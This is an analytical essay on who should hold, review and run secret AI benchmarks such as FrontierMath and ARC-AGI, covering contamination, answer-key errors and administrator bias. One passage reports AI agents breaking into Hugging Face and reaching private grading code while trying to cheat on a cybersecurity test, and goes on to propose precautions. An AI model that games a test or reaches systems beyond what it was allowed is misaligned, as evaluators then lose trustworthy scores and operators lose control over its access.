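OpenAI had also promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Critics objected that nobody outside the company could check whether it kept such a promise, even a written one. They added that a company can gain from a test without training on it. If its researchers run every experimental model on 250 hard problems, they learn which methods work, an advantage over competitors who don't have the problems. Some critics objected more to the secrecy than to the access, because mathematicians who would have refused to help an AI developer were not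 given the choice.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI replied that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Besiroglu argued that developers themselves benefit from uncontaminated tests. That is true of a company's researchers, who need to know whether a new method works, but a high score helps sell the model even if the test was contaminated. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, told critics that he believed OpenAI's report of its result, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

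None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The arrangement was at fault because it left outsiders with only the company's word on the day OpenAI announced a record. The held-out set that could have provided a check was not yet finished.

### What OpenAI can see of the held-out problems

Accounts of the held-out set have sometimes conflicted. Glazer said that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to its problems and that the test would be "airtight", as Montti reported in Search Engine Journal. But under Epoch's published terms, OpenAI was to receive all 50 problem statements. Both can be true only if Epoch planned to run the test before handing over the statements.

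Epoch later added Tier 4, a group of still harder problems, to the original Tiers 1–3, and kept more of it back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the numbers:

| Part of FrontierMath (first version) | Problems | OpenAI has the statements | OpenAI has the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Yes | Yes |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Yes | Yes |
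| Tier 4, held out | 20 | No | No |

OpenAI therefore had the solutions to 265 of the 338 problems, or 78%. Epoch AI has since corrected many faulty problems, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI has "exclusive access to a subset" of the new version.

The last row of the table covers only what Epoch gave OpenAI as the test's funder. OpenAI's servers also receive the questions whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI model over the internet. For the runs in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, staff gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI through the companies' web applications and marked the answers by hand. All three companies' servers received the 20 held-out problems, but not the solutions.

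### What 50 problems can show

Epoch can compare a model's scores on the shared and held-out problems, as researchers did with the two halves of GIM. Glazer said Epoch was choosing the held-out problems at random from a larger batch of new ones, which should keep the two groups about equally hard. But with only 50 problems, the comparison can detect only a large leak.

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 25%, close to the score OpenAI announced for o3. The standard error of its score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or 6.1 percentage points, on 50 problems and 2.7 points on the other 250 problems. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(6.1² + 2.7²), or 6.7 points, so a gap would have to be at least about 13 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

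The model would have to memorise about 44 of the 250 shared answers to produce a gap of 13 points, and this would add 11 points to its score on the whole test. Even then, chance would hide the gap about half the time. A larger held-out set would help, but however many problems Epoch held back, the score on the 250 shared problems would still be uncertain enough to hide a gap of 5 points.

The check is even weaker against the critics' other worry, that OpenAI might use the problems to choose between versions of a model. Picking the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions on a 300-item test adds about 5 points by chance (calculated in an earlier section), far less than the 13 that would stand out. Practice on similar problems would produce no gap for the check to detect.

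Epoch's real comparisons show that small problem sets provide little evidence about whether a leak affected scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems shared with OpenAI and 42% of those held out. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5, so the results are compatible with no leak or with a serious one. In Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had not received, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Contamination can't explain a gap in that direction, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. If the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 are just harder, models from companies that never had the answers should show a similar gap, which would be worth checking.

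High scores make the held-out problems more informative. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4. The revised tier has 41 unpublished problems, so the model could have missed only about one. It must have solved almost all the problems whose answers Epoch had withheld, which access to the shared answers cannot explain.

### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize also accepts money from AI companies, but its policy gives no sponsor access to its unpublished tasks. It divides its tasks into three sets according to how much each use exposes them. In an ARC-AGI task, the candidate sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe a contest on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, which drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams.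 It worked like this:

1. Anyone could train on the public tasks, including 400 meant for learning the format.
2. During the contest, the public standings showed each team's score on 120 semi-private tasks.
3. Teams had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores, as ARC Prize explains in the contest's rules.
4. The final scores came from another 120 tasks, the private set, on machines without internet access.

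The final tasks were new, so a team that had climbed the standings by luck or by many tries could not keep that advantage. The semi-private tasks are also used to test commercial models through APIs, so ARC Prize expects them to leak first.

The private set resembles NIST's sequestered images and has the same drawback. Entries must run without internet access, a rule ARC Prize kept in 2026, so nobody can enter a model that runs only on its developer's servers, such as GPT or Claude. The models that most people use therefore cannot be tested on the best-protected tasks.

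ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models could have been trained on the public tasks, so if the gap narrows over time, the semi-private ones may have leaked too. But the gap also narrows when models approach 100% on both sets, so the sign is ambiguous. When outsiders submit systems for verification on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize expects the public and semi-private scores to agree within 3 points. At 50% accuracy, a score on 120 tasks has a standard error of 4.6 points, so even a system that had seen neither set could miss that target by chance.

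A secret set also weakens with age. After its 2024 contest, ARC Prize acknowledged that the first version's private set had only 100 tasks and had not changed since 2019. It now aims to release a new version about once a year. That may still be too slow, because a set can become too easy before anyone leaks it. ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grids with small interactive games, came out in March 2026. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored up to 99.9% on the benchmark's semi-private set.

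Secrecy has not stopped models from being trained on ARC's format either. The organisers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. They believe this helps models on the secret tasks, which resemble the public ones, but cannot say how much, or whether developers included the material on purpose.

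Contestants may prepare in the same way. The winners in 2025 relied heavily on synthetic (computer-generated) training data and scored 24% on the private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%. Scores could rise this much without anyone having seen a private task. Private-set scores cannot show whether the rise reflects better reasoning in general or better preparation for this kind of puzzle, since both would raise them.

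### Keeping the model out

A model that can use tools may look for the answers by itself, so the custodian may need to guard against models as well as companies. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI disclosed that some agents had also reached private grading code on its own research computers.

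A contract with the developer does not prevent a model from finding the answers itself, because this can happen without anyone at the developer wanting them. The custodian therefore has to count the model among those not allowed to see the answers. The simplest precaution is to keep the answers and marking program off any machine the model can reach. The administrator can collect the model's finished work, end the session, and send the work to a scorer elsewhere. In a programming test, the scorer can run the hidden checks on a fresh copy of the code.

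A model with internet access may find material that gives an answer away, even if nobody leaked it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch allows such searches because mathematicians use the literature too, but a shortcut like this makes the problem easier than its author intended.

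A model can also reveal a secret question by pasting a sentence from it into a search engine, because the company that runs the search engine then has that sentence. ARC Prize keeps web search off for this reason. For its 68 unsolved problems, Epoch instead gives models an offline collection of mathematics papers, which they can search without sending anything out.

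## Checking a test that few people may see

When a custodian limits who may read a test, fewer people can find its mistakes. Suppose each qualified reader has a 20% chance of noticing a particular wrong answer. If the readers work independently, two of them will both miss it 64% of the time, while twenty will all miss it about 1% of the time.

Dividing the jobs adds to the problem. A mathematician who wrote a question may see at once that a model's "wrong" answer is better than the official one, but an administrator who does not know the field sees only that the marking program gave it no marks. Ofqual feared a similar loss of quality if teachers stopped writing exam papers.

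### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its mostly secret mathematics test. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems that Epoch corrected and 12 that it removed, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The new version has 338 problems.

According to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*, a second mathematician had already checked each problem in the test, and a further review of 35 problems had found two wrong answers, six missing assumptions and two answers that were too easy to guess. If no problem had two of these faults, 10 of the 35 were faulty, or 29%. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 45%, so Epoch had early reason to suspect a high error rate. Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems were wrong, counting only fatal ambiguities and faults in the answers or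 marking programs.

By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. It later used AI to help review the whole test, and reported in a notice of 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the test before Epoch released the corrected version. The oldest problems dated from October 2024 and the newest from June 2025, so an error present from the start could have gone uncorrected for 11 to 20 months.

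During that time people drew conclusions from the scores. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled 127 runs of various models, which between them had solved 165 of 290 unpublished problems, or 57%, at least once. Epoch guessed that more runs would raise this to 70% at most. It allowed 10% for errors and concluded that the other 20% were probably beyond the models of the day. But the later review found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, which leaves 57% without a known error. These are not necessarily the same problems that the models solved, because some sound problems were surely too hard, and a model can sometimes reach the official answer to a faulty one. Still, many of the failures that seemed to show the models' limits may have been due to errors in the answer key.

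GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 more than doubled after Epoch corrected 12 of the tier's problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 35.4% on the original tier, which is 17 of the 48 unpublished problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75%, or 31 of 41, on the corrected tier. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 corrected problems before and solved them all afterwards, it would have reached only 29 of 41, or 71%. The corrections could therefore explain most of the rise, and different test settings or chance must explain the rest. Comparing Claude Fable 5's new score of 88% with GPT-5.5's old one would give a gap of 53 points instead of 13.

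Epoch AI reports that scores rose across models while the rankings stayed similar, as one would expect if every strong model loses the same mark when an official answer is wrong. As with contamination, a ranking can remain valid despite faults that make a fixed threshold meaningless. If a regulator had required extra safeguards for models scoring above 60% on Tier 4, GPT-5.5 would have been exempt under the old version but not under the new one.

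A model that gives the same wrong answer as the official key has probably seen the key, because correct work would give a different answer. Epoch could count how often OpenAI's models matched the key's wrong answers on the problems whose solutions OpenAI held, and compare that rate with the rate for other companies' models.

### Whether openness brings faster correction

Humanity's Last Exam is a useful comparison because its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, published most of its questions in January 2025, so anyone could check them. In July 2025 the research nonprofit FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. FutureHouse used an AI agent to compare the answers with the literature, and human experts then checked a sample. The test's makers reviewed such questions themselves and estimated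 the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%.

The way the makers chose questions is a more likely cause of these errors than a lack of staff. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) credits more than 60 auditors at Scale AI alone, but the makers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose 10% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models match the official answer on 70% of the sound questions but on none of the faulty ones. The filter then keeps all the faulty questions and only 30% of the sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or 27%. With a stronger model, the filter removes more of the sound questions, and the faulty share rises further.

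*HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic revision of the test, sorts the faults into errors in the question, the answer and the worked solution. The distinction matters for scores because a worked solution with a bad step may still reach the right answer, while a question that leaves out an assumption may not have one. One category covers problems that later theoretical results have invalidated, so even a test that was correct when released needs checking again.

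Outsiders took six months to find a serious problem in the public test, and didn't need anyone's permission. Epoch announced a comparable finding more than 14 months after finishing the first 300 FrontierMath problems, and few other people could have made it. The comparison favours openness, but checking a chemistry answer against the literature also usually takes less time than solving a research problem in mathematics.

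Making tests public did not get them fixed quickly either. Anyone can check a published test, but someone still needs a reason to do the work. *HLE-Verified* appeared 13 months after the original test. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. FrontierMath's small public set, dated February 2025, contained a misstated problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch corrected it no earlier than January 2026, although several models had been answering the misstated version correctly.

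### Private questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and its design public. They define the content as the questions, the official answers, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches, and the formula that combines the marks into a score. They define the design as the ability the test should measure and the evidence that the scores measure it. They apply this division to five tests, including the SAT, which US colleges use in admissions, and HELM, a collection of AI tests from Stanford.

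| Test | Questions | What outsiders know about the design | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Secret while in use | Test specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Whether the scores are useful, but not each current item |
| NIST's face recognition test | Secret images | Protocols, error measures and analyses by demographic group | The method, but not the labels on the images |
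| Scale AI's SEAL | Secret | Broad subjects and a general account of the method | Very little |
| Chatbot Arena | New requests from visitors | The rules, the voting data and the ranking formula | The ranking, but not results that developers withheld |
| HELM | Public, apart from some medical items | All 42 scenarios and seven measures | Almost everything, including individual answers |

The SAT comes closest to the proposal, but so many people take it that its statisticians can spot a bad item from the results, for example if strong candidates miss it as often as weak ones. An AI test has only a handful of strong candidates, and when they all fail an item, the item may be faulty or just hard.

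The proposal is less clear about scoring rules. Truong and colleagues define these as private content, but elsewhere they list scoring criteria among the things a designer should publish. Their discussion of Chatbot Arena leans towards secrecy, arguing that developers who know a ranking formula are tempted to optimise for it, and it mentions Meta's private variants as a related problem. But Meta did not need to know the formula to pick its highest-scoring variant and withhold the rest. It would be better to publish the general scoring formula and the reporting rules, and hide only the answers and any marking rule that reveals an answer.

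FrontierMath shows a more serious gap. Its design was already largely public, including the difficulty levels, the prompt and a few sample problems, but most of the errors were in the problems that outsiders could not read. A public design lets people ask whether a test measures the right thing, but it doesn't let them check whether the answer to a particular question is correct.

### Contesting a secret score

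A person who fails a secret test can't point out which question was wrong. FrontierMath's secrecy also affected companies unequally, because OpenAI owned the first 300 problems and could compare its models' answers with most of the official ones, while its competitors could not. Being unable to challenge a question matters little when a company only loses a place on a leaderboard, but it matters more if a government uses the result to block a product.

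The US Federal Reserve has faced this objection from the banks it supervises. Every year it estimates how much capital the largest banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. A scenario specifies unemployment, house prices and other conditions over time, and the Fed uses models to calculate each bank's losses under it. A bank with larger projected losses must generally hold more capital, which it cannot pay out to shareholders. For years the Fed released each scenario only after the date of the balance sheets it used, and it described its models without publishing them in full.

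In December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other business groups sued. They argued that the models and scenarios in effect set binding requirements, so the law entitled the public to see them and comment on them first. They also complained that the requirements rose and fell from year to year in ways that banks could not explain or plan for.

The Fed had defended partial secrecy in 2019. It said a bank with the full models could rearrange its business to improve its result without reducing its risk. It also said banks might copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, and then all overlook the same danger. An earlier case gives some support to this caution. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published its stress test in full, and the test gave no useful warning before the government had to rescue both companies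 in 2008. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had left the model unchanged while mortgages became riskier and had used too mild a scenario for house prices, so publication was at most part of the explanation for the test's failure.

In October 2025 the Fed changed its position and proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them and on each year's scenarios. It also proposed to record balance sheets on 30 September instead of 31 December, so that banks still could not adjust them after reading the scenario. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the plan, warning that it would help banks game the test and make the models harder to update. In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep the existing capital requirements until 2027 while it considered the comments.

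The banks have a stronger claim to see the Fed's models than an AI developer has to see a benchmark's questions. They cannot refuse the test, and a bank that wants to exploit a published model must change its real loans and investments, which costs money and may make the bank safer. A developer that has the questions can cheaply train on them and improve only its score. If a licence ever depends on an AI test, however, the developer will need a way to challenge the result. The Fed already allowed such challenges without publishing its models. In August 2024 it lowered Goldman Sachs's capital buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% after the bank asked it to reconsider, although the Fed was reviewing its own work.

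### Letting more people check

A custodian can start with reviewers who promise secrecy. They see the questions and answers, while the public sees only the error rate they report, and so does the developer as long as the reviewers do not work for it. FrontierMath had such reviewers, so having them is not enough. Reviewers are more likely to notice a mistake if they solve the problem before looking at the official solution, since a fluent argument can make a bad step easy to miss. The sample also has to be large. If the error rate is near 30%, checking 80 randomly chosen problems estimates it to within about 10 percentage points. The custodian should publish that estimate even if it is embarrassing.

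Sample items let everybody see what a test is like, but they also show the developer the format, which helps it practise. A few samples can reveal a very high error rate. If 42% of problems are faulty and the designer publishes 12 at random, the chance that all 12 are sound is 0.58¹², or about 1 in 700. If only 7% are faulty, the chance that all 12 are sound is 42%. This check works only if the samples are random and competent people examine them. A designer who publishes the 12 best-checked problems gives outsiders a false idea of the rest.

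After a run, people who did not take part in it can review the disputed items. An administrator can find many of these without understanding the subject, by looking for answers that were marked wrong but that models from different companies agree on. For example, several models gave 281718171540, the correct answer to FrontierMath's misstated public problem, and two models are very unlikely to guess the same 12-digit number. Such agreement on an answer marked wrong probably comes from an error in the key, a misleading question or a shared mistake. The reviewers would see the question, the official answer and the models' answers without the models' names. The developer would learn only its revised score, because telling it which items were in dispute would help it work out the test's contents.

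If the reviewers look only at answers that lost marks, every correction raises a score, and errors that gave undeserved marks remain. To avoid bias, the reviewers should also check a random sample of accepted answers and apply each correction to every model.

The custodian can also publish items after their last use. Everyone can then see them, including developers, who can train on them but can no longer use them to gain on that test. First Proof (2026), a test of AI on research mathematics, did this quickly. Five systems attempted ten problems between 2 and 5 October, and 30 experts graded the anonymised solutions on 8 and 9 October. On 14 October the organisers released the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the system logs, so anyone who disagreed with a grade could look up the reasons for it.

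Publishing the problems means that every round needs a new set, which keeps the sets small. OpenAI's model solved seven of the ten problems. If we treat those ten as a sample from a larger field, that score has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Publication also comes too late to help anyone who has already acted on a wrong score, so it works best together with a review before the results come out.

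AI-assisted audits can cover a whole test instead of a sample. Human review alone has limits, even on a careful project. *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose makers gave each task an average of three hours of human review. An outsider still thought the test worth rechecking with a language model, and could do so because the tasks were public.

Only the custodian can arrange such an audit of a secret test, and the audit may expose more than an ordinary run does, because the auditing model needs the official answers as well as the questions. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives both. The custodian can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though such a model may be weaker and miss more errors. Otherwise, the audit requires the same retention agreements or secure hardware as a test run.

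The auditing model may also share the mistakes of the models under test. If it comes from the same company as one of them, it may make the same error and report a correct official answer as wrong. Using models from several companies reduces this risk but exposes the test to more companies. Human experts should make the final decision, as they did for FrontierMath. The AI review had flagged about a third of the problems there, and the final share with errors was 42%, so the flags alone would probably have missed some errors, unless Epoch was using a broader definition of an error by then.

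AI audits also tend to come late in a test's life, because a model that can find a mistake in a research-level solution can usually solve many problems of that difficulty. Claude Fable 5 could already solve most of the corrected test in the week Epoch released it, so the test was becoming less useful for telling the best models apart. For a new test that is too hard for every current model, the custodian still has to rely mainly on human reviewers.

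## Running and scoring the test

Two administrators can report very different scores for the same model on the same questions because they set different conditions, handle broken runs differently or accept different answers. The strict claim that designers should not run their own tests depends on how much these choices let a designer influence the result, and on how much worse the test works when someone else runs it.

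### What the administrator decides

The table lists eight decisions that remain open after the designer has finished the questions. The figures for named models come from published results, and the others are worked examples.

| Decision | What it can do to the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Different wordings and settings gave the model gpt-oss between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond |
| Scaffold | A change of scaffold moved GPT-5 by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified |
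| Tools | A model with a web browser may find the answers online, while one without a calculator may slip on arithmetic |
| Computing budget | OpenAI's own figures for o3 on FrontierMath ran from about 10% to 25% |
| Attempts | A model that solves a problem one time in four has a 90% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries |
| Failed runs | If 5% of requests fail and the administrator counts them as wrong, a score of 80% becomes 76% |
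| Dropped items | A model that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70%, but could score anything from 67% to 71% on the full 500 |
| Unclear answers | If 10 of 200 answers name two options, accepting or rejecting them changes the score by 5 points |

Prompts matter less than they once did. Epoch AI looked at four popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found four wordings of the instructions and three settings for the randomness of the model's output. When it ran gpt-oss with various prompts and settings, the scores differed by six points, a range that chance alone could produce with so few questions.

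The scaffold has a much larger effect on long tasks, such as repairing a program. An administrator who adapts the scaffold to each model gets better work from the models but can no longer compare them fairly, and may end up fitting the scaffold to the test. Even the format of the requests can matter. In the tau-bench test, a model deals with a simulated customer. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a 23-point difference on this test between its own connection and the standard one that most companies support.

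Many errors come from the companies that host open-weight models. Epoch AI found hosts that refused requests when busy, returned empty answers, or cut answers off earlier than they advertised. How the administrator handles such failures can matter as much as the failures themselves. Suppose a length limit cuts off 20 of a model's 200 answers. The model gets 160 of the other 180 right, and with more room it would have got 8 of the 20 right, so its proper score is 84%. Counting the 20 as wrong lowers the score to 80%, while dropping them raises it to 89%, because questions that need long answers tend to be harder.

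Administrators sometimes have a legitimate reason to drop items from a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because it could not get the rest to work on its systems. But readers need to know that the administrator dropped items, and whether it chose them before or after seeing the results.

Keeping test questions private can make these problems worse. The developer's own service is usually the most reliable place to run its model, but Epoch AI notes that it often offers weaker data security than other hosts. An administrator with private questions may therefore choose another host and get a lower score because of that host's faults. This affects new models most, because hosts take time to fix bugs and evaluators want to publish quickly.

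An honest administrator could defend any of the choices in the table. Making them after seeing the scores is dangerous, because trying several reasonable settings and reporting the best result inflates the score, just as testing many versions of a model does.

### Two scores for o3

Two honest scores can differ widely, as they did for OpenAI's o3. According to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch AI tested the released model on FrontierMath and published its result on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10%, whereas OpenAI had announced 25% in December 2024.

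Chance is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so the standard errors are about 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points, and the 15-point gap is about four times the standard error of the difference. At least four things differed between the two runs:

| Difference | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A version that OpenAI had not released | The released version |
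| Computing budget | Very large for the 25% figure | Probably smaller |
| Problem set | 180 problems from November 2024 | 290 problems from February 2025 |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own, possibly more powerful | Epoch's own |

The change in problems cannot explain the whole gap if the 290 problems included the earlier 180. OpenAI's score means o3 solved about 45 of the 180. If it had solved the same 45 in April and none of the 110 new ones, it would have scored 16%. It scored 10%, or 29 problems, so it must have failed at least 16 that it had solved before.

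The computing budget could explain the whole gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the 25% came from o3 in "aggressive" settings for computing used while answering. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which BusinessGhana reports was about the same as Epoch's. If that lower score came from the same version of o3 and the same problems with less computing, then a smaller budget was enough to lower o3's score from 25% to 10%.

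That does not prove that the budget caused the gap in April, because the model had changed too. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general. ARC Prize, which had tested the earlier version on its puzzles, also described the public o3 as a different model. A model that is cheaper to run may well be worse at hard mathematics, but the two published scores cannot show how much worse.

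To separate the causes, an administrator would have to start from Epoch's April settings and change one thing at a time, restoring the old version in one run, the large budget in another, and the 180 problems in a third. Only OpenAI could have supplied the old version. The administrator would need further runs to find out whether the causes reinforce each other, for example because the old version made better use of a large budget.

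The two scores were also useful for different purposes. A customer choosing a model in April needed to know what the released version could do at an ordinary price. The December score was more useful for forecasting AI progress, because performance that is expensive one year may be cheap the next. Most of the confusion came from publishing results for "o3 on FrontierMath" as if that described a single test.

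### Repeating the developers' own tests

On simpler tests, outsiders usually get much the same results as developers. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond runs with the published scores of eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick exceeded Epoch's by the most, at 69.8% against 67%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement was rare.

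The companies' scores could still have a small upward bias. Seven of the companies had published their own scores, and six of those were higher than Epoch's. Across all seven, the companies' scores were higher by an average of 1.1 points. If Epoch's errors for the seven models were independent, that average would have a standard error of about one point, so it could be due to chance. But Epoch's margins of error are about the size expected from chance in the choice of 198 questions, and Epoch and the companies used the same questions. The uncertainty in the differences is therefore probably smaller than those margins suggest, so Epoch's test could miss a small but consistent excess.

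An outside evaluator's score can also agree with the developer's because of how the evaluator checks its set-up. Epoch describes how evaluators do this by trying to reproduce known scores. An evaluator who looks for faults only until the score matches the developer's will confirm that score more often than an independent check should. It is safer to check the set-up on older models, without using the new model's published score.

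An administrator also has little to decide when running GPQA-Diamond, since each item is a question with four possible answers. The comparison therefore shows that companies did not grossly misreport results on a simple test, but it is weak evidence about tests in which the model works for hours with tools. On those tests, the choice of scaffold alone can change a score by more than ten points.

### Administrators who want a high score

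Schools provide better evidence about what happens when the people who administer a test have a stake in the result, because researchers can compare thousands of classes. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for cheating by teachers and school officials in Chicago between 1993 and 2000, using the answers that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave to every question on the city's yearly multiple-choice test.

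Jacob and Levitt looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for classes whose answers showed strange patterns, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets. Either can happen by chance, so they counted the classes that had both. In the simplest version of their method, if a share *s* of honest classes has the jump, a share *a* has the strange answers, and the two are unrelated, chance should produce both in *N* × *s* × *a* of *N* classes. Any excess over that number estimates how many classes cheated. With 1,000 classes and both shares at 5%, chance should produce two or three such classes, so finding 40 would suggest that about 37 cheated.

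They found cheating in about 200 classes a year, or 4–5% of those they studied. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses careful cheats and teachers who merely allow extra time. Cheating also responded to incentives. After 1996, when the city began putting low-scoring schools on probation and holding back low-scoring pupils, cheating rose sharply in classes with many weak pupils but not in others.

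The city then let the two economists test their method. In spring 2002, three to four weeks after the first test, specially trained staff from the central office gave 117 classes a different version and guarded the answer sheets closely. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that reading scores fell by 16.2 points in the classes the economists had judged most likely to have cheated, slightly more than a pupil normally gains in a year. They fell by only 2.3 points in classes chosen at random, and rose slightly in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers.

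The retest did not count towards anything, so pupils may have tried less hard. If that had caused the fall of 16.2 points, the random classes and the honest high achievers should have fallen by a similar amount. Most of the retested classes were under suspicion, so the retest does not measure the average effect of letting schools run their own tests. If 4.5% of classes cheat and gain 16 points each, the average over all classes rises by only about 0.7 points, so it can look almost unchanged even when some classes' scores are worthless.

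*When the Cat is Near, the Mice Won't Play* (Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco, 2012) comes closer to measuring the effect of who administers a test. In 2009–10 Italy's national testing institute, INVALSI, sent outside examiners to randomly selected primary school classes. The share of correct answers in these classes was 3.6 to 5.4 percentage points lower than in schools with no outside examiner. Other classes in the visited schools also scored about one point lower, perhaps because their teachers feared the examiner might look in.

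On a questionnaire, fifth-graders with an outside examiner reported no more anxiety than the others, and by some measures less, although a stranger in the room might have made them nervous. Their answers were also more varied, as one would expect if fewer pupils were copying or hearing the answers from a teacher. For a question with *A* options, of which a share *s*ₐ of the class chose option *a*, the researchers measured variety as (1 − Σ*s*ₐ²) / (1 − 1/*A*). This is 0 if the whole class gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly.

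A teacher from the same school who taught neither the class nor the subject supervised the comparison classes. In Chicago, too, teachers did not usually supervise their own pupils. So passing the job to a colleague did not solve the problem in either place, probably because colleagues share an interest in the school's reputation. This is a reason to doubt that a separate testing team inside an AI company is as good as an outside administrator.

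The Italian examiners also copied the pupils' answers onto the official sheets. In other classes, a teacher from the school did this with the class's own teacher. The study therefore can't show whether the higher scores arose during the test or during the copying. According to later work by Angrist, Battistin and Vuri, some of the manipulation in southern Italy happened because teachers took shortcuts when copying the answers, which suggests that laziness was as much a cause as ambition.

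UK examination rules treat the subject teacher as the main risk. JCQ, which represents the exam boards, publishes *Instructions for Conducting Examinations (ICE)*. The edition covering examinations up to August 2026 requires schools to make sure, "wherever possible", that nobody who teaches the subject supervises the examination. It also bars supervisors from reading the question paper during the examination.

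Examinations that need expert help are exceptions. An art teacher normally supervises timed art examinations, and the school can add other supervisors in case the teacher has to help a candidate. In Northern Ireland's science practicals, a teacher of the subject must be there at the start to deal with technical and safety problems. An AI agent working with software tools is more like a pupil in a laboratory than one writing an essay, so its test may need someone present who knows the equipment.

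In all this evidence, the people running the test wanted the candidates to do well. Developers want the same for their models, so the evidence is a good reason to keep them from running tests that matter. It is a much weaker reason to keep test designers from doing so, because they usually gain nothing when a particular model does well.

### Scorers who know the hoped-for result

New York's high school examinations show what can happen when scorers know the pass mark. Teachers marked the papers at their pupils' own schools, and pupils needed 55 or 65 points out of 100 to pass, depending on the diploma. Andrews (2016) reports that pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

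*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues) estimates that between 2004 and 2010 teachers raised more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just short of passing, or about 6% of all exam papers. Rewards and penalties for schools did not explain the pattern, and the researchers think many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. So a scorer can produce a biased result without having a financial interest in it.

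A rule meant to make marking more accurate probably made it easier for teachers to manipulate scores. In mathematics and science, they had to re-mark failing papers with scores from 60 to 64, but not papers that had just passed. Re-marking could therefore turn a fail into a pass but hardly ever the reverse. When the state ended this re-marking in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools began to mark the papers at central locations.

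Most of the improvement therefore came while schools were still marking their own pupils' papers. Publicity may explain some of it, since the researchers' early findings had appeared in the Wall Street Journal. Even so, changing the rules seems to have reduced the problem more than changing the markers did, although both were needed to end it.

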